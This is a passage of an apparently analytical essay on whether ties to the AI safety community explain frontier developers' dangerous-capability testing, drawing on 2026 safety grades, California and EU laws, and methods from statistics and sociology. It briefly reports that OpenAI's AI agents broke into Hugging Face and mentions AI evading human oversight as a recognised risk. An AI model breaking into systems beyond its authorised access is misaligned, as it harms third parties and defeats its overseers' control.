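Headquarters can be ambiguous as well. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A company's home country also may not explain its commitments. Naver, a South Korean company, published a safety framework before South Korea's law took effect, and none of its models is among the three that CSIS lists above 10²⁶ calculations.

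Companies may also respond to governments that have no testing law. The US federal government has none, but CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer that fears such an order has good reason to test its models for hacking ability and share the results with the US government. DeepSeek has more to fear from the Chinese government, which reportedly restricts what the company tells the media.

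OpenAI's dispute with California shows that a company can also have reason to fear older laws. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Lawsuits like this could lead companies to test more carefully, but they could also lead them to promise less in public.

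A company's fear also depends on whether it expects a government to use its powers. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

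Researchers need different data for different meanings of jurisdiction. The location of a company's headquarters may be a fair guide to whom it can easily hire and which government can put the most pressure on its leaders. To find out which testing duties apply, researchers need to know each model's size, where the company offers it and the date.

### Whether location predicts the 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index offers a rough check on whether location matters. The table lists Google DeepMind with its American parent.

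| Based in | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Risk assessment grades, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | C+, C+, C+, D+, D− |
| China | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | F, F, F |
| France | Mistral 0.33 | F |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. They come from three parts of the world, which is why the Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety a global problem. American companies' scores also range from 0.65 to 2.66, which is far more variation than a shared location could explain.

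The location of a company's headquarters does predict its grades to some extent. American companies average about 1.8 overall and Chinese ones about 0.7. In risk assessment, the part of the index closest to dangerous capability testing, every company outside the United States received an F and no American company did.

All four developers with a ties score above zero are American. xAI is the only American company in the index with a ties score of zero for 2026. It did worse overall than both Z.ai and Alibaba, and it got a D− for risk assessment. Being American therefore seems to help little without ties or the factors that accompany them, though one company is weak evidence for that conclusion.

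Mistral's last place is harder to reconcile with the idea that strict laws produce thorough testing. The institute notes the contrast with Europe's leading role in regulation. One possible reason is that the institute's evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and until then Mistral had less to lose by doing little.

Another possible reason is that companies can give European regulators documents the public never sees. A company that signs the Code gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. CSIS lists publishing the framework, possibly in summary form, as a duty under all the rules it compared. But under the Code, companies need to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral, which also did not answer the institute's survey, may have given the AI Office a framework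 that the institute's reviewers could not see.

A company covered by SB 53 has to publish its framework, while one covered only by European law may not have to. If both run the same tests, the first will look more thorough, which makes the comparison between Europe and America less fair. However, secrecy probably doesn't explain all of Mistral's low score, because reviewers also criticized its models' weak results on safety benchmarks.

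The institute says that the rating for each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not the company's own leadership on safety. It describes leaving safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". This is the institute's judgement, and it doesn't estimate how the companies would have scored under other rules. The rules also can't explain why DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points lower than the other two.

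If the institute is right, these companies' safety practices are poor evidence for either side. A sceptic could cite them to show that governments can get developers to act on safety without a safety community. But the companies' Fs for risk assessment suggest that the rules have not led them to publish much testing for dangerous capabilities, which is the practice in dispute.

### Compliance frameworks at Anthropic and xAI

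Anthropic and xAI had very different ties to the safety community, but in late 2025 both prepared for the same California law, SB 53. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law on 19 December. Eleven days later, xAI (2025) updated its own framework, which says that it complies with SB 53 and quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The approaching deadline is the most obvious explanation for the timing. By January 2026, the law required a framework from any developer above its thresholds, so counting published frameworks would have shown no difference between the two companies and revealed little about their ties.

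The content of a framework is more informative, because SB 53 leaves much of it to the developer. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also kept the lenient limit on lying that critics had already attacked. For cyberattacks, it relied on the model's basic refusals, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. So the law may have affected when xAI published its framework without making its standards for loss of control stricter.

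Anthropic had a voluntary safety policy long before the law and kept it alongside the compliance document. The effect of ties to the safety community may therefore be easiest to see in what companies do beyond the legal minimum. Even there, the beliefs of Anthropic's founders and its more capable models could explain the difference between Anthropic and other developers.

xAI rewrote its framework again for 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU gained its enforcement powers. xAI (2026) takes its terminology from the EU Code and adds harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code covers and SB 53 does not. It also promises a full risk assessment of xAI's frontier models at least once a year. Where the December version gave numerical limits, the new section on deciding which risks are acceptable refers to risk tiers and safety margins.

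European law appears to have had a more visible effect on xAI, a U.S. company, than on Mistral, a French one. This fits the explanation that a company's legal duties depend on the markets it serves rather than where it is headquartered. The new version of xAI's document came out too late to affect the company's July grades, and a better document would not prove that xAI had improved its tests.

### Developers just above and below a threshold

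Legal thresholds could offer a fairer comparison than countries do. One developer might train its largest model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ calculations and another with 1.1 × 10²⁶. Their models and budgets are probably similar, but SB 53 covers only the second, provided its revenue is high enough. If testing jumps at the threshold, the law is the likely cause. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design:

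*effect of the legal duty = average testing just above the threshold − average testing just below it*

This would measure the effect of the law, not of ties, but it could still help with the question about ties by showing how much the law masks their effect. In the hypothetical example below, each number is how many dangerous capabilities an average developer tests for.

| | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
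|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | 5 | 6 |
| Weak ties | 1 | 4 |

The law adds one test for strongly tied developers and three for weakly tied ones, which had been running fewer. The gap between them is therefore four tests below the law's threshold and two above it. A study limited to developers that the law covers would measure half the gap that exists where companies are free to choose. Researchers would still need to adjust the gap below the threshold for founders' beliefs and the other confounders.

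There are currently far too few developers to compare those just above SB 53's compute threshold with those just below it. CSIS lists three models above 10²⁶ calculations, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and concludes that the law would in practice cover only those two companies. Yet Anthropic has also published a compliance framework, so either it has trained larger models than outsiders can confirm or it expects to do so soon. In either case, outsiders can't reliably tell which developers are just below the threshold.

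Companies also know the threshold in advance, so one that dislikes testing might stop a training run slightly early to avoid the law. Developers just below the threshold would then differ in their attitudes from those just above it, which would bring back the self-selection problem. Others may comply early because their next model will be larger. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer begins training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

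The revenue threshold is harder to manipulate, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. Developers below $500 million still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they don't have to publish a framework or summarize risk assessments. Comparing developers just above and below this threshold would therefore isolate the duties that matter most here. But companies that train such large models on so little revenue are hard to find. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, paired the same computing threshold with a training cost of at least $100 million. Revenue from affiliates also counts, so a small AI unit inside a large corporation is above the threshold.

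The EU's lower threshold has more models near it. But training compute is often estimated by outsiders, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two could easily put a model on the wrong side. The AI Office can also designate models below the threshold, so a model below it may have the same duties as one above it.

A change in a threshold might be more useful for comparing developers than the threshold itself. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. If legislators then lowered the compute threshold, the law would newly cover some developers that had not changed anything. Researchers could compare changes in testing at those developers with changes at developers that remained exempt.

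## Shared exposure and the missing untreated group

Even a developer exempt from every AI law can read the safety frameworks its rivals publish. This is a problem for the natural experiment's third premise, that one developer's ties do not affect another developer's testing. If the safety community's work also reaches weakly tied developers, they are not an untreated group, and comparing them with strongly tied developers shows only what a developer's own ties add to this shared exposure.

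### What reaches every developer

Most routes for spillover are open to any company:

- METR offers example frameworks on its website, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier.
- Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and suggested how each company could improve on each one. Any other company can read the suggestions.
- Rivals' safety reports show which tests are feasible. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the same measure impractical.
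- Summits turn dangerous capabilities into a diplomatic subject. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work toward shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.
- Government institutes test models from companies with few ties, such as xAI and Moonshot.
- Journalists and customers ask what a model can do, and they have had more reason to ask since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

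Some of this comes from outside the safety community. A bank worried about hacking might press its AI supplier for test results even if no safety nonprofit had ever existed.

### How subtraction removes shared influence

A simple model divides a developer's testing into three parts:

*testing = influence common to all + effect of own ties + other causes*

Suppose an outside rater scores testing out of 100, and other causes, such as commercial motives, give every developer 30 points. The safety community's templates, papers and summits raise everyone by another 20, and a developer's own ties add 5. Strongly tied developers then score 55 and weakly tied ones score 50:

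*(20 + 5 + 30) − (20 + 30) = 5*

The community added 25 points to the strongly tied developers' scores and 20 to the weakly tied developers' scores, but comparing the two groups shows only the five-point difference.

Now suppose that governments, acting entirely for their own reasons, supply the 20 points instead. The scores don't change.

| | Community supplies the shared 20 points | Governments supply them |
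|---|---|---|
| Strongly tied developers' score | 55 | 55 |
| Weakly tied developers' score | 50 | 50 |
| Gap | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone's score if the community had never existed | 30 | 50 |
| Total influence, if half of developers have strong ties | 22.5 | 2.5 |

If the community supplied the shared points, its total influence is nine times as large as if it did not, but a researcher would collect the same data in both cases. The researcher could not tell these cases apart by scoring more developers or by scoring them more precisely.

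### Interference between developers

Statisticians call the third premise the assumption of no interference. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) traces it to David Cox, who wrote in 1958 that there is no interference if the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the other units receive. In farming experiments, researchers can sometimes prevent interference by leaving fallow rows between plots. AI companies can't be separated like this, because their staff move between them and read the same papers.

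Assigning ties at random would not fix the problem. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a proof that when one unit's treatment affects other units, a difference between group averages mixes direct effects with spillover, even if treatment is random. One remedy is to record both each unit's own treatment and its exposure to the treatment of others. For AI developers, a researcher could record each developer's ties and the number of frameworks its rivals had published. But on any given date that number is nearly the same for every developer, so there is almost no variation in exposure to compare.

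Vaccine researchers have a better remedy. A vaccine can protect people who never receive it, because their neighbours stop infecting them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that randomly assign communities different levels of vaccine coverage, then randomly choose who gets the vaccine within each. Researchers can measure the direct effect by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people at the same level of coverage, and the spillover by comparing unvaccinated people at two different levels. The method requires communities that don't infect one another, but the AI industry is more like a single community.

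The effect of own ties corresponds to the direct effect, which *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines at a fixed level of coverage. The size of this effect can change with coverage. Suppose safety staff add 25 points to a company's score because they write its framework and design its tests. Once METR publishes a template worth 20 points, companies without such staff can copy it, while companies with them gain nothing new. The scores are again 55 and 50. The effect of own ties has fallen from 25 points to five because the community's template raised the scores of companies without safety staff.

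The safety community's total influence is the difference between today's industry and one in which the community never existed. No real developer belongs to the second industry, so the comparison has no untreated group.

### Galton's problem and the reflection problem

Anthropologists met a version of this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Edward Tylor's 1889 paper, *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, compared customs of marriage and descent in about 350 societies and treated the patterns as evidence of how institutions develop. Francis Galton objected that the societies were not independent pieces of evidence, because they might share a custom through borrowing or a common ancestor. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

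Twelve safety frameworks are not twelve independent decisions either. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula gives the number of independent frameworks that would tell a researcher as much about the average:

*12 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 11) ≈ 1.8*

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. If a sceptic counts nine late adopters as nine companies that each saw the need for testing independently, they are probably counting some of the same reasons several times.

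The economist Charles Manski studied a related question, whether someone who sees only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named this the reflection problem. For developers, the simplest version is:

*a developer's testing = its own reasons + β × the industry average*

Here β is how strongly developers respond to one another. Averaging both sides over the whole industry gives:

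*industry average = average of own reasons ÷ (1 − β)*

If the industry average for testing is 40 points, developers' own reasons might account for all 40, with developers ignoring each other (β = 0), or for only 20, with developers responding strongly to each other (β = 0.5). Data on testing are consistent with both explanations.

Manski found that researchers can sometimes separate the two if they already know which groups people look to, and if those groups differ in the right way. It is not obvious whether Naver looks to Anthropic, to other South Korean companies or to both, and Manski proved that this can't be learned from data on behaviour alone. In an earlier draft, Manski (1991) also names two other kinds of evidence, controlled experiments and people's own statements about why they acted, but only the statements are a realistic option for AI developers.

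### The missing intercept

On a graph with ties on the horizontal axis and testing on the vertical axis, comparing developers gives the slope of a line. Anything that moved all developers together is part of the intercept, the line's height where ties are zero. Macroeconomists say that comparisons between regions have a "missing intercept" because they reveal the slope but not how much a policy shifted the whole line. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) expresses the effect on the treated group as the gap between the groups plus the treatment's effect on the controls.

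*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) gives the example of a rise in US government spending that sends more money to Virginia than to Wisconsin. Comparing the two states shows how much local spending raises local output. But higher national spending can also raise interest rates, which reduces output in both states, and this shared effect cancels out in the comparison. In the paper's simplified model, an extra dollar of local spending raises local output by exactly a dollar, but an extra dollar of national spending raises national output by less than a dollar.

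So the total effect can be smaller than the comparison suggests. The same could happen with AI developers if trailing companies cut their own tests because METR or a rival has already tested a stronger model. Chodorow-Reich, an economist at Harvard, notes that economists can sometimes use theory to determine the direction of spillover and so bound the total effect. If shared influence only increases testing, the effect of a developer's own ties is a lower bound on the community's total effect on strongly tied developers. That assumption is plausible, but it may not hold because developers might rely on rivals' tests.

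The missing term can also be close to zero, as *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2021) estimated for stimulus checks funded by government borrowing. The arithmetic shows only that a comparison leaves out the shared influence, and other evidence is needed to establish whether that influence was large.

Matthes and colleagues recover the missing term by combining comparisons between places with data on how all the places change over time. With yearly data on US states, the method gave relatively little information about the national effect of government spending. It worked better in a study of stock market wealth that used quarterly data on counties. A dozen developers observed for about three years provide far less data than the states did.

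### A heart trial in which the control group improved

In the 1970s, American researchers running the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial (MRFIT) randomly assigned 12,866 men at high risk of heart disease to two groups. Men in the special intervention group received treatment for high blood pressure, counselling to stop smoking and advice on lowering cholesterol. Men in the usual-care group went to their own doctors, though the researchers examined the men every year and sent the doctors the results.

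Both groups became healthier. After six years, 50% of the smokers in the intervention group said they had quit, but so did 29% of those in usual care. The researchers had expected 187 coronary deaths among the usual-care men by then, but only 104 occurred.

The final difference was small. Over an average of seven years, 17.9 men per 1,000 died of coronary heart disease in the intervention group and 19.3 in the usual-care group, according to *Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (1982). That is a 7.1% reduction, with a margin of error from a 15% increase to a 25% reduction.

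The trial compared an intensive program for quitting smoking and lowering blood pressure with a milder version of the same changes among the usual-care men. Someone who assumed those men were untreated might wrongly conclude that the changes do little for the heart. Weakly tied AI developers may likewise be getting a milder version of the safety community's influence.

However, the usual-care group's low death rate did not all come from healthier habits. *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited* (Stamler, Neaton and colleagues, 2012) also cites the effect of pre-trial screening on death rates and the national trend in coronary deaths. A sceptic can similarly argue that some of the late adopters' testing may reflect more capable models or cheaper test sets.

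Stamler and colleagues also found a benefit that the original comparison had missed. When they counted serious nonfatal events, such as heart attacks and heart surgery, along with deaths, 520 men in the intervention group were affected, compared with 602 in usual care, a 14% lower risk. They chose this combined outcome after the trial ended, which weakens the result. Still, a more sensitive measure of developers' testing might also reveal an effect of ties to the safety community that a count of published frameworks misses.

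The MRFIT researchers had measured both groups at the start, so they could see that the controls had changed. A similar comparison over time is possible for AI, since very few evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks in May 2023 and many developers now report such tests. However, the safety community, governments and more dangerous models could all have contributed to this increase.

### Who shaped the Seoul commitments and the state laws

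Summits and laws are the shared influences that are hardest to attribute. The safety community deserves credit for the testing that followed if safety researchers persuaded governments to act, but not if governments would have acted anyway.

There is good evidence that the safety community shaped the form of the Seoul commitments. METR says it introduced the idea of a safety policy in 2023, and companies promised in Seoul to publish such policies. The think tank CSIS believes the text probably came out of negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, so they could easily agree to a promise that resembled their own practice.

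The same negotiations gave influence to companies with other concerns. CSIS places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compared, and says companies prefer flexible rules that leave decisions to them. Some of the twenty signatories may have mainly wanted to keep the text weak.

The later state laws have a similar history. Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules while legislators were debating the main bills, and CSIS says the company explicitly meant it to inform those bills. The resulting laws resemble what leading developers were already doing. But legislators in California and New York dropped a requirement to use outside evaluators such as METR. If safety nonprofits had controlled the drafting, that requirement would probably have survived.

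METR also works directly with governments. It gives technical help to the European AI Office, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium that the US government set up. These relationships give METR a way to influence officials, but they don't show that any official changed a rule because of its advice.

### Governments' own reasons to act

China offers the clearest evidence that a government can require assessments without the safety community's influence. Its generative AI rules took effect a month before Anthropic published the first safety policy. But the rules mostly concern forbidden content, so they don't show that China would have asked anyone to test for dangerous capabilities.

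The US government's behaviour in 2026 is more relevant. President Trump's administration opposed state AI laws, and the federal testing institute had dropped the word "safety" from its name. Then, in April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release, and in June it set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access.

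National security is the obvious motive, and officials who disliked AI regulation had little reason to help the safety community. But they first became alarmed after a restricted release by Anthropic, which has some of the strongest ties to that community of any developer. If another company had put the same model on general sale, officials might have been even more alarmed, or might have learned of the danger only after an attack.

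The risks governments ask about offer some further evidence of the safety community's influence. Governments worried about chemical and biological weapons long before anyone worried about language models, so the community's influence isn't needed to explain their interest in those tests. Loss of control is a more distinctive concern of the community. According to Freshfields, the ministers in Seoul gave an AI system's ability to evade human oversight as an example of a severe risk, and CSIS finds that most of the American state bills it examined cover loss of control. This is harder to explain without the community's influence, although neither source traces how the concern reached the people who wrote the texts.

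The community probably had more effect on what governments asked for than on whether they acted. Estimates of its influence can change a great deal depending on how much of the governments' effect is credited to it. In the earlier example, governments raised every developer's score by 20 points. If they would have raised it by only 12 without safety researchers' ideas and advice, the community gets credit for the other eight. Its total influence is then 10.5 points instead of 2.5, but the gap between strongly and weakly tied developers is still five.

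### What to hold constant

A summit that affects every developer equally can't create a gap between them on a given date, so it can't confound that comparison. It can confound the comparison if it affects some developers more than others. For example, a company might meet METR's staff at a summit and start testing because a minister there asked it to. The summit would then have caused both the tie and the tests, and a study that ignored the summit would wrongly attribute the tests to the tie.

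Signing can also be a mediator. If a company's safety researchers persuade its chief executive to sign the Seoul commitments, and the company then tests more to keep its promise, signing is one of the ways its ties to the safety community led to more testing.

| What happened | To estimate the effect of own ties | To estimate total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acted for their own reasons | Compare developers under the same government pressure | Keep the government pressure in the imagined world without the community |
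| The community persuaded governments to act | Compare developers under the same government pressure | Remove the pressure from that imagined world |
| A developer's own safety staff persuaded it to sign | Do not hold signing constant | Do not hold signing constant |

Researchers who want to know the effect of a developer's own ties can therefore adjust for laws without working out who inspired them. Those who want to know the safety community's total influence have to judge what governments would have done without it, and records of how officials drafted the rules would help them more than further data on developers.

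Many policies will be only partly due to the safety community. A government might have acted without it, but a year later or with a different list of dangers. The imagined world without the community should then include that later or different policy.

### Companies that never signed or never published

The nearest thing to an untreated group is the companies that stayed out of the Seoul process. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from before late 2025, covers the twenty signatories, twelve of which had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

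The six signatories without a framework are a poor control group because they also received the treatment, having made the same promise to the same governments as the other fourteen. Counting them as untreated would also sort companies by the outcome, so all of the "treated" companies and none of the "untreated" ones would have a framework even if signing changed nothing. The MRFIT researchers avoided this mistake by counting men who kept smoking in the group they had been randomly assigned to.

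Comparing signatories with companies that never signed is more reasonable. Three of the 20 signatories had frameworks before the summit, and nine of the other 17 later published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, did not. If signing made no difference and every company had the same nine-in-17 chance of publishing, there would be about a 22% chance that neither of them published. Adding Moonshot, which is also missing from METR's list, lowers the chance to about 10%. This is weak evidence that signing mattered, and self-selection weakens it further, since companies that already planned to publish had less to lose by signing.

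The companies that never signed the Seoul commitments were also exposed. An article from the think tank Carnegie, linked from METR's list, describes how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones, and its title names DeepSeek among the companies making similar promises. This is Galton's problem again, because the Chinese text could have borrowed from Seoul or responded to the same worries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) publicly graded DeepSeek and Alibaba, and European law can also cover both. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability after government tests, which suggests that spillover can reach a company that never signed anything.

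But exposure does not guarantee an effect. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation when it released its R1 model in January 2025, although the version of its paper that the journal Nature published that September included one. Shared influence therefore had no effect on the safety tests DeepSeek published at R1's release, unless outside pressure had discouraged it from publishing. This makes it unrealistic to assume an influence of 20 points on every developer, as the examples above do.

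In that narrow sense, DeepSeek may have been close to untreated in early 2025. But comparing it with a weakly tied American developer, such as Amazon, would not isolate the effect of shared influence, because the two companies also differed in openness, jurisdiction and how freely they could talk to outsiders, and DeepSeek may have run tests that it never published.

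## Why organisations come to resemble one another

Twelve AI companies with different products, owners and home countries have published safety frameworks that have many parts in common. Sociologists have a general theory of why organisations in the same field grow alike. A sceptic could use it to explain the late adopters without crediting the safety community. On this account, Amazon and Naver published frameworks because people now expect large AI companies to have one.

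The theory fits much of the evidence, but it describes how practices spread, for example through law or imitation, and does not explain how they originate.

### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed the theory of institutional isomorphism, which holds that organisations take on the same form because they adapt to what society expects of them. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, reprinted 2000) argues that this happens because the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of research on the theory and describes the three pressures that produce isomorphism.

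Coercive pressure comes from governments and other powerful parties, such as a customer that buys only from certified suppliers. xAI, for example, switched to the EU Code's terminology just before enforcement began.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because organizations that don't know what to do often copy peers that seem successful or influential. Nobody knows exactly which test result makes a model too dangerous to release, so a company writing its first framework has good reason to read its rivals' frameworks. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of its members' threshold names, Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google's earlier "Critical Capability Levels". The similarity suggests copying but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also call their highest risk level "critical".

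Normative pressure comes from shared ideas about proper conduct, which people often learn in professional training and take from job to job. A researcher who trained at MATS or worked at METR may think that any competent test should draw out a model's full abilities, whichever company pays for the test.

### Safety researchers as a profession

If a safety researcher joins a late adopter and persuades it to test properly, the company has responded to both normative pressure and the safety community. Safety researchers help set the profession's norms, so attributing a company's framework to those norms does not provide a rival explanation to the community's influence.

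The other two pressures can also transmit the community's influence, because safety researchers may have helped shape both the policies that companies copy and the laws they obey. Isomorphism is an alternative explanation to the community's influence only where the law, the admired company or the professional norm would have been much the same without the community.

Professions other than safety research are also involved. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, which specialists refined over decades in fields such as aviation and medical devices. The standards consider how severe and how likely a harm is, while the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, often without stating how these relate to severity and likelihood. Some frameworks also provide for outsiders to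 stress-test the model, which the standards rarely mention.

Safety frameworks mostly don't use the vocabulary of ordinary corporate risk managers, as they probably would if those managers had invented them. This is modest evidence that the frameworks originated closer to the safety community. But some of their content comes from elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks drew on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security, and that developers adapted threat modeling (working out how an attacker might cause harm) from cybersecurity.

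### Telling the pressures apart

Each pressure should leave different traces.

| Pressure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Companies act near a legal deadline and use the law's terms | Similar companies outside the law's reach do the same |
| Mimetic | A framework repeats a particular rival's quirks and changes when the rival's does | Frameworks share only what the subject requires |
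| Normative | Practices follow people who change jobs, and survive when rivals drop them | Companies with many safety staff drop the practices as readily as others |

Cases where the pressures conflict are the most informative. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of mutual fund companies deciding whether to offer index funds and socially responsible funds, which were controversial at the time. Financial analysts as a profession disliked these funds, and companies where analysts had a lot of influence were much slower to offer them, even though competitors were doing so.

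Pledges to pause development unilaterally offer a similar test. Many safety researchers value such pledges, while competition gives companies a reason to abandon them. If normative pressure were the strongest, developers with many safety staff should have kept their pledges longest. But the three pioneers have all weakened or dropped theirs, as has Meta. Professional norms were apparently too weak to protect a commitment that could make a company lose its lead, though they may still influence how it tests its models.

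The pressures will often be hard to separate, even with good records. In another study in the review, a leading bank tended to imitate prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. Copying a prestigious firm is mimetic, but copying an executive's former employer could be mimetic or normative, since the executive may believe that its way was right. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that researchers have done little work on how the pressures interact.

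### Early need and later legitimacy

One of the theory's best-known findings comes from Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of how formal civil service procedures for city employees spread across the United States between 1880 and 1935. Cities that adopted the procedures before 1915 seem to have been solving specific problems in their own administrations. Later adopters were responding more to a growing belief that a proper city government had such procedures.

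*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) found a similar pattern in how organisations implement a practice. The study used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to examine total quality management, a set of methods for improving how an organisation works. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version, which made them look more legitimate.

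By analogy, Anthropic may have written a safety framework because it feared what its models could do, while late adopters may have written theirs because respectable developers were expected to have one. But we can't tell from the analogy who made frameworks respectable, and METR was trying to make them so.

The division between early and late adopters may not be so neat. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 2009 study which found that early and late adopters alike expected to gain both efficiency and legitimacy. Late adopters may also have waited to see whether a practice worked, which would be sensible.

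The hospitals' pattern doesn't fit the frameworks very well either. It suggests that late adopters should all produce the standard version. Some did follow the pioneers closely, but METR points out that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks specific to particular uses of AI instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

### Policies that change little

Late adopters might also publish a framework and carry on as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this decoupling in 1977. An organisation facing inefficient or contradictory demands can satisfy them on paper by setting up the expected policy or department, while its employees continue to work in whatever way they find effective. This succeeds only if outsiders trust the organisation to do what it says, so it has reason to avoid inspection.

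Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a radical reform at Sweden's national railway. Managers expected near chaos, but found that the reform had barely affected the trains or the people supervising them.

Decoupling seems to be more common among late adopters. When large American companies introduced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives, those that did so late were less likely to implement them. A related study found that share prices rose when companies adopted a respected practice, whether or not they implemented it. An AI developer could likewise gain customers' confidence by publishing a framework it barely uses.

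But a policy adopted for appearances can still change what an organisation does. After civil rights laws required fair hiring, American employers set up equal employment offices, sometimes only for show. The staff tried to do the job anyway, and hiring practices eventually changed. A safety team hired to improve a company's reputation might also change its practices, in which case the safety community would have gained influence after the company published its framework.

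A company can also carry out its policy in full and still achieve little, because the policy is a poor means to its end. Researchers call this means-ends decoupling. For example, xAI could run its benchmark for lying on every model and report every result honestly without learning much about loss of control.

### Cheap and costly elements

If late adopters mainly want to look responsible, the parts of a framework that are easy to carry out should spread further than the difficult ones. METR's count of nine common elements allows a rough test of this. Accountability provisions and plans to update the policy appear in all 12 frameworks, while commitments to elicit a model's full capabilities appear in seven.

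The three pioneers have all nine elements, which is unsurprising because METR's analysis began in August 2024 with three policies, apparently theirs. The useful variation is among the nine late adopters.

| Element | Late adopters that include it |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 9 |
| Plans to update the policy | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
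| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Elicitation of full capabilities | 4 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction. METR counts a company as having accountability or update provisions if it states an intention to oversee or revise its policy, which takes almost no effort. Elicitation requires skilled staff and computing time for every serious test, and a company that halts development could lose its place in the market.

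Protecting weights against capable thieves is expensive, yet every late adopter except Naver promises to do it. This is probably because a company with closed models has to protect its weights anyway, since they are among its most valuable property. Safeguards on deployed models also cost money, but customers want them. So costly elements do spread when they serve the company's own interests. Elicitation and halting conditions, which mostly protect other people, have spread least.

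The gaps also suggest that companies treat the frameworks as real commitments. A company that expected nobody to check could promise elicitation and halting conditions without risk, so leaving them out makes more sense if it thinks a regulator, a journalist or its own staff might hold it to them. However, some omissions may be oversights, and a company may do more than it writes down.

### The Frontier Model Forum as a channel

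Companies can also learn from each other through an industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. In one report, it finds an emerging consensus on three kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covers at least two of them.

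*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that membership might matter. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the Biden administration about safety, security and public trust. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on about 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

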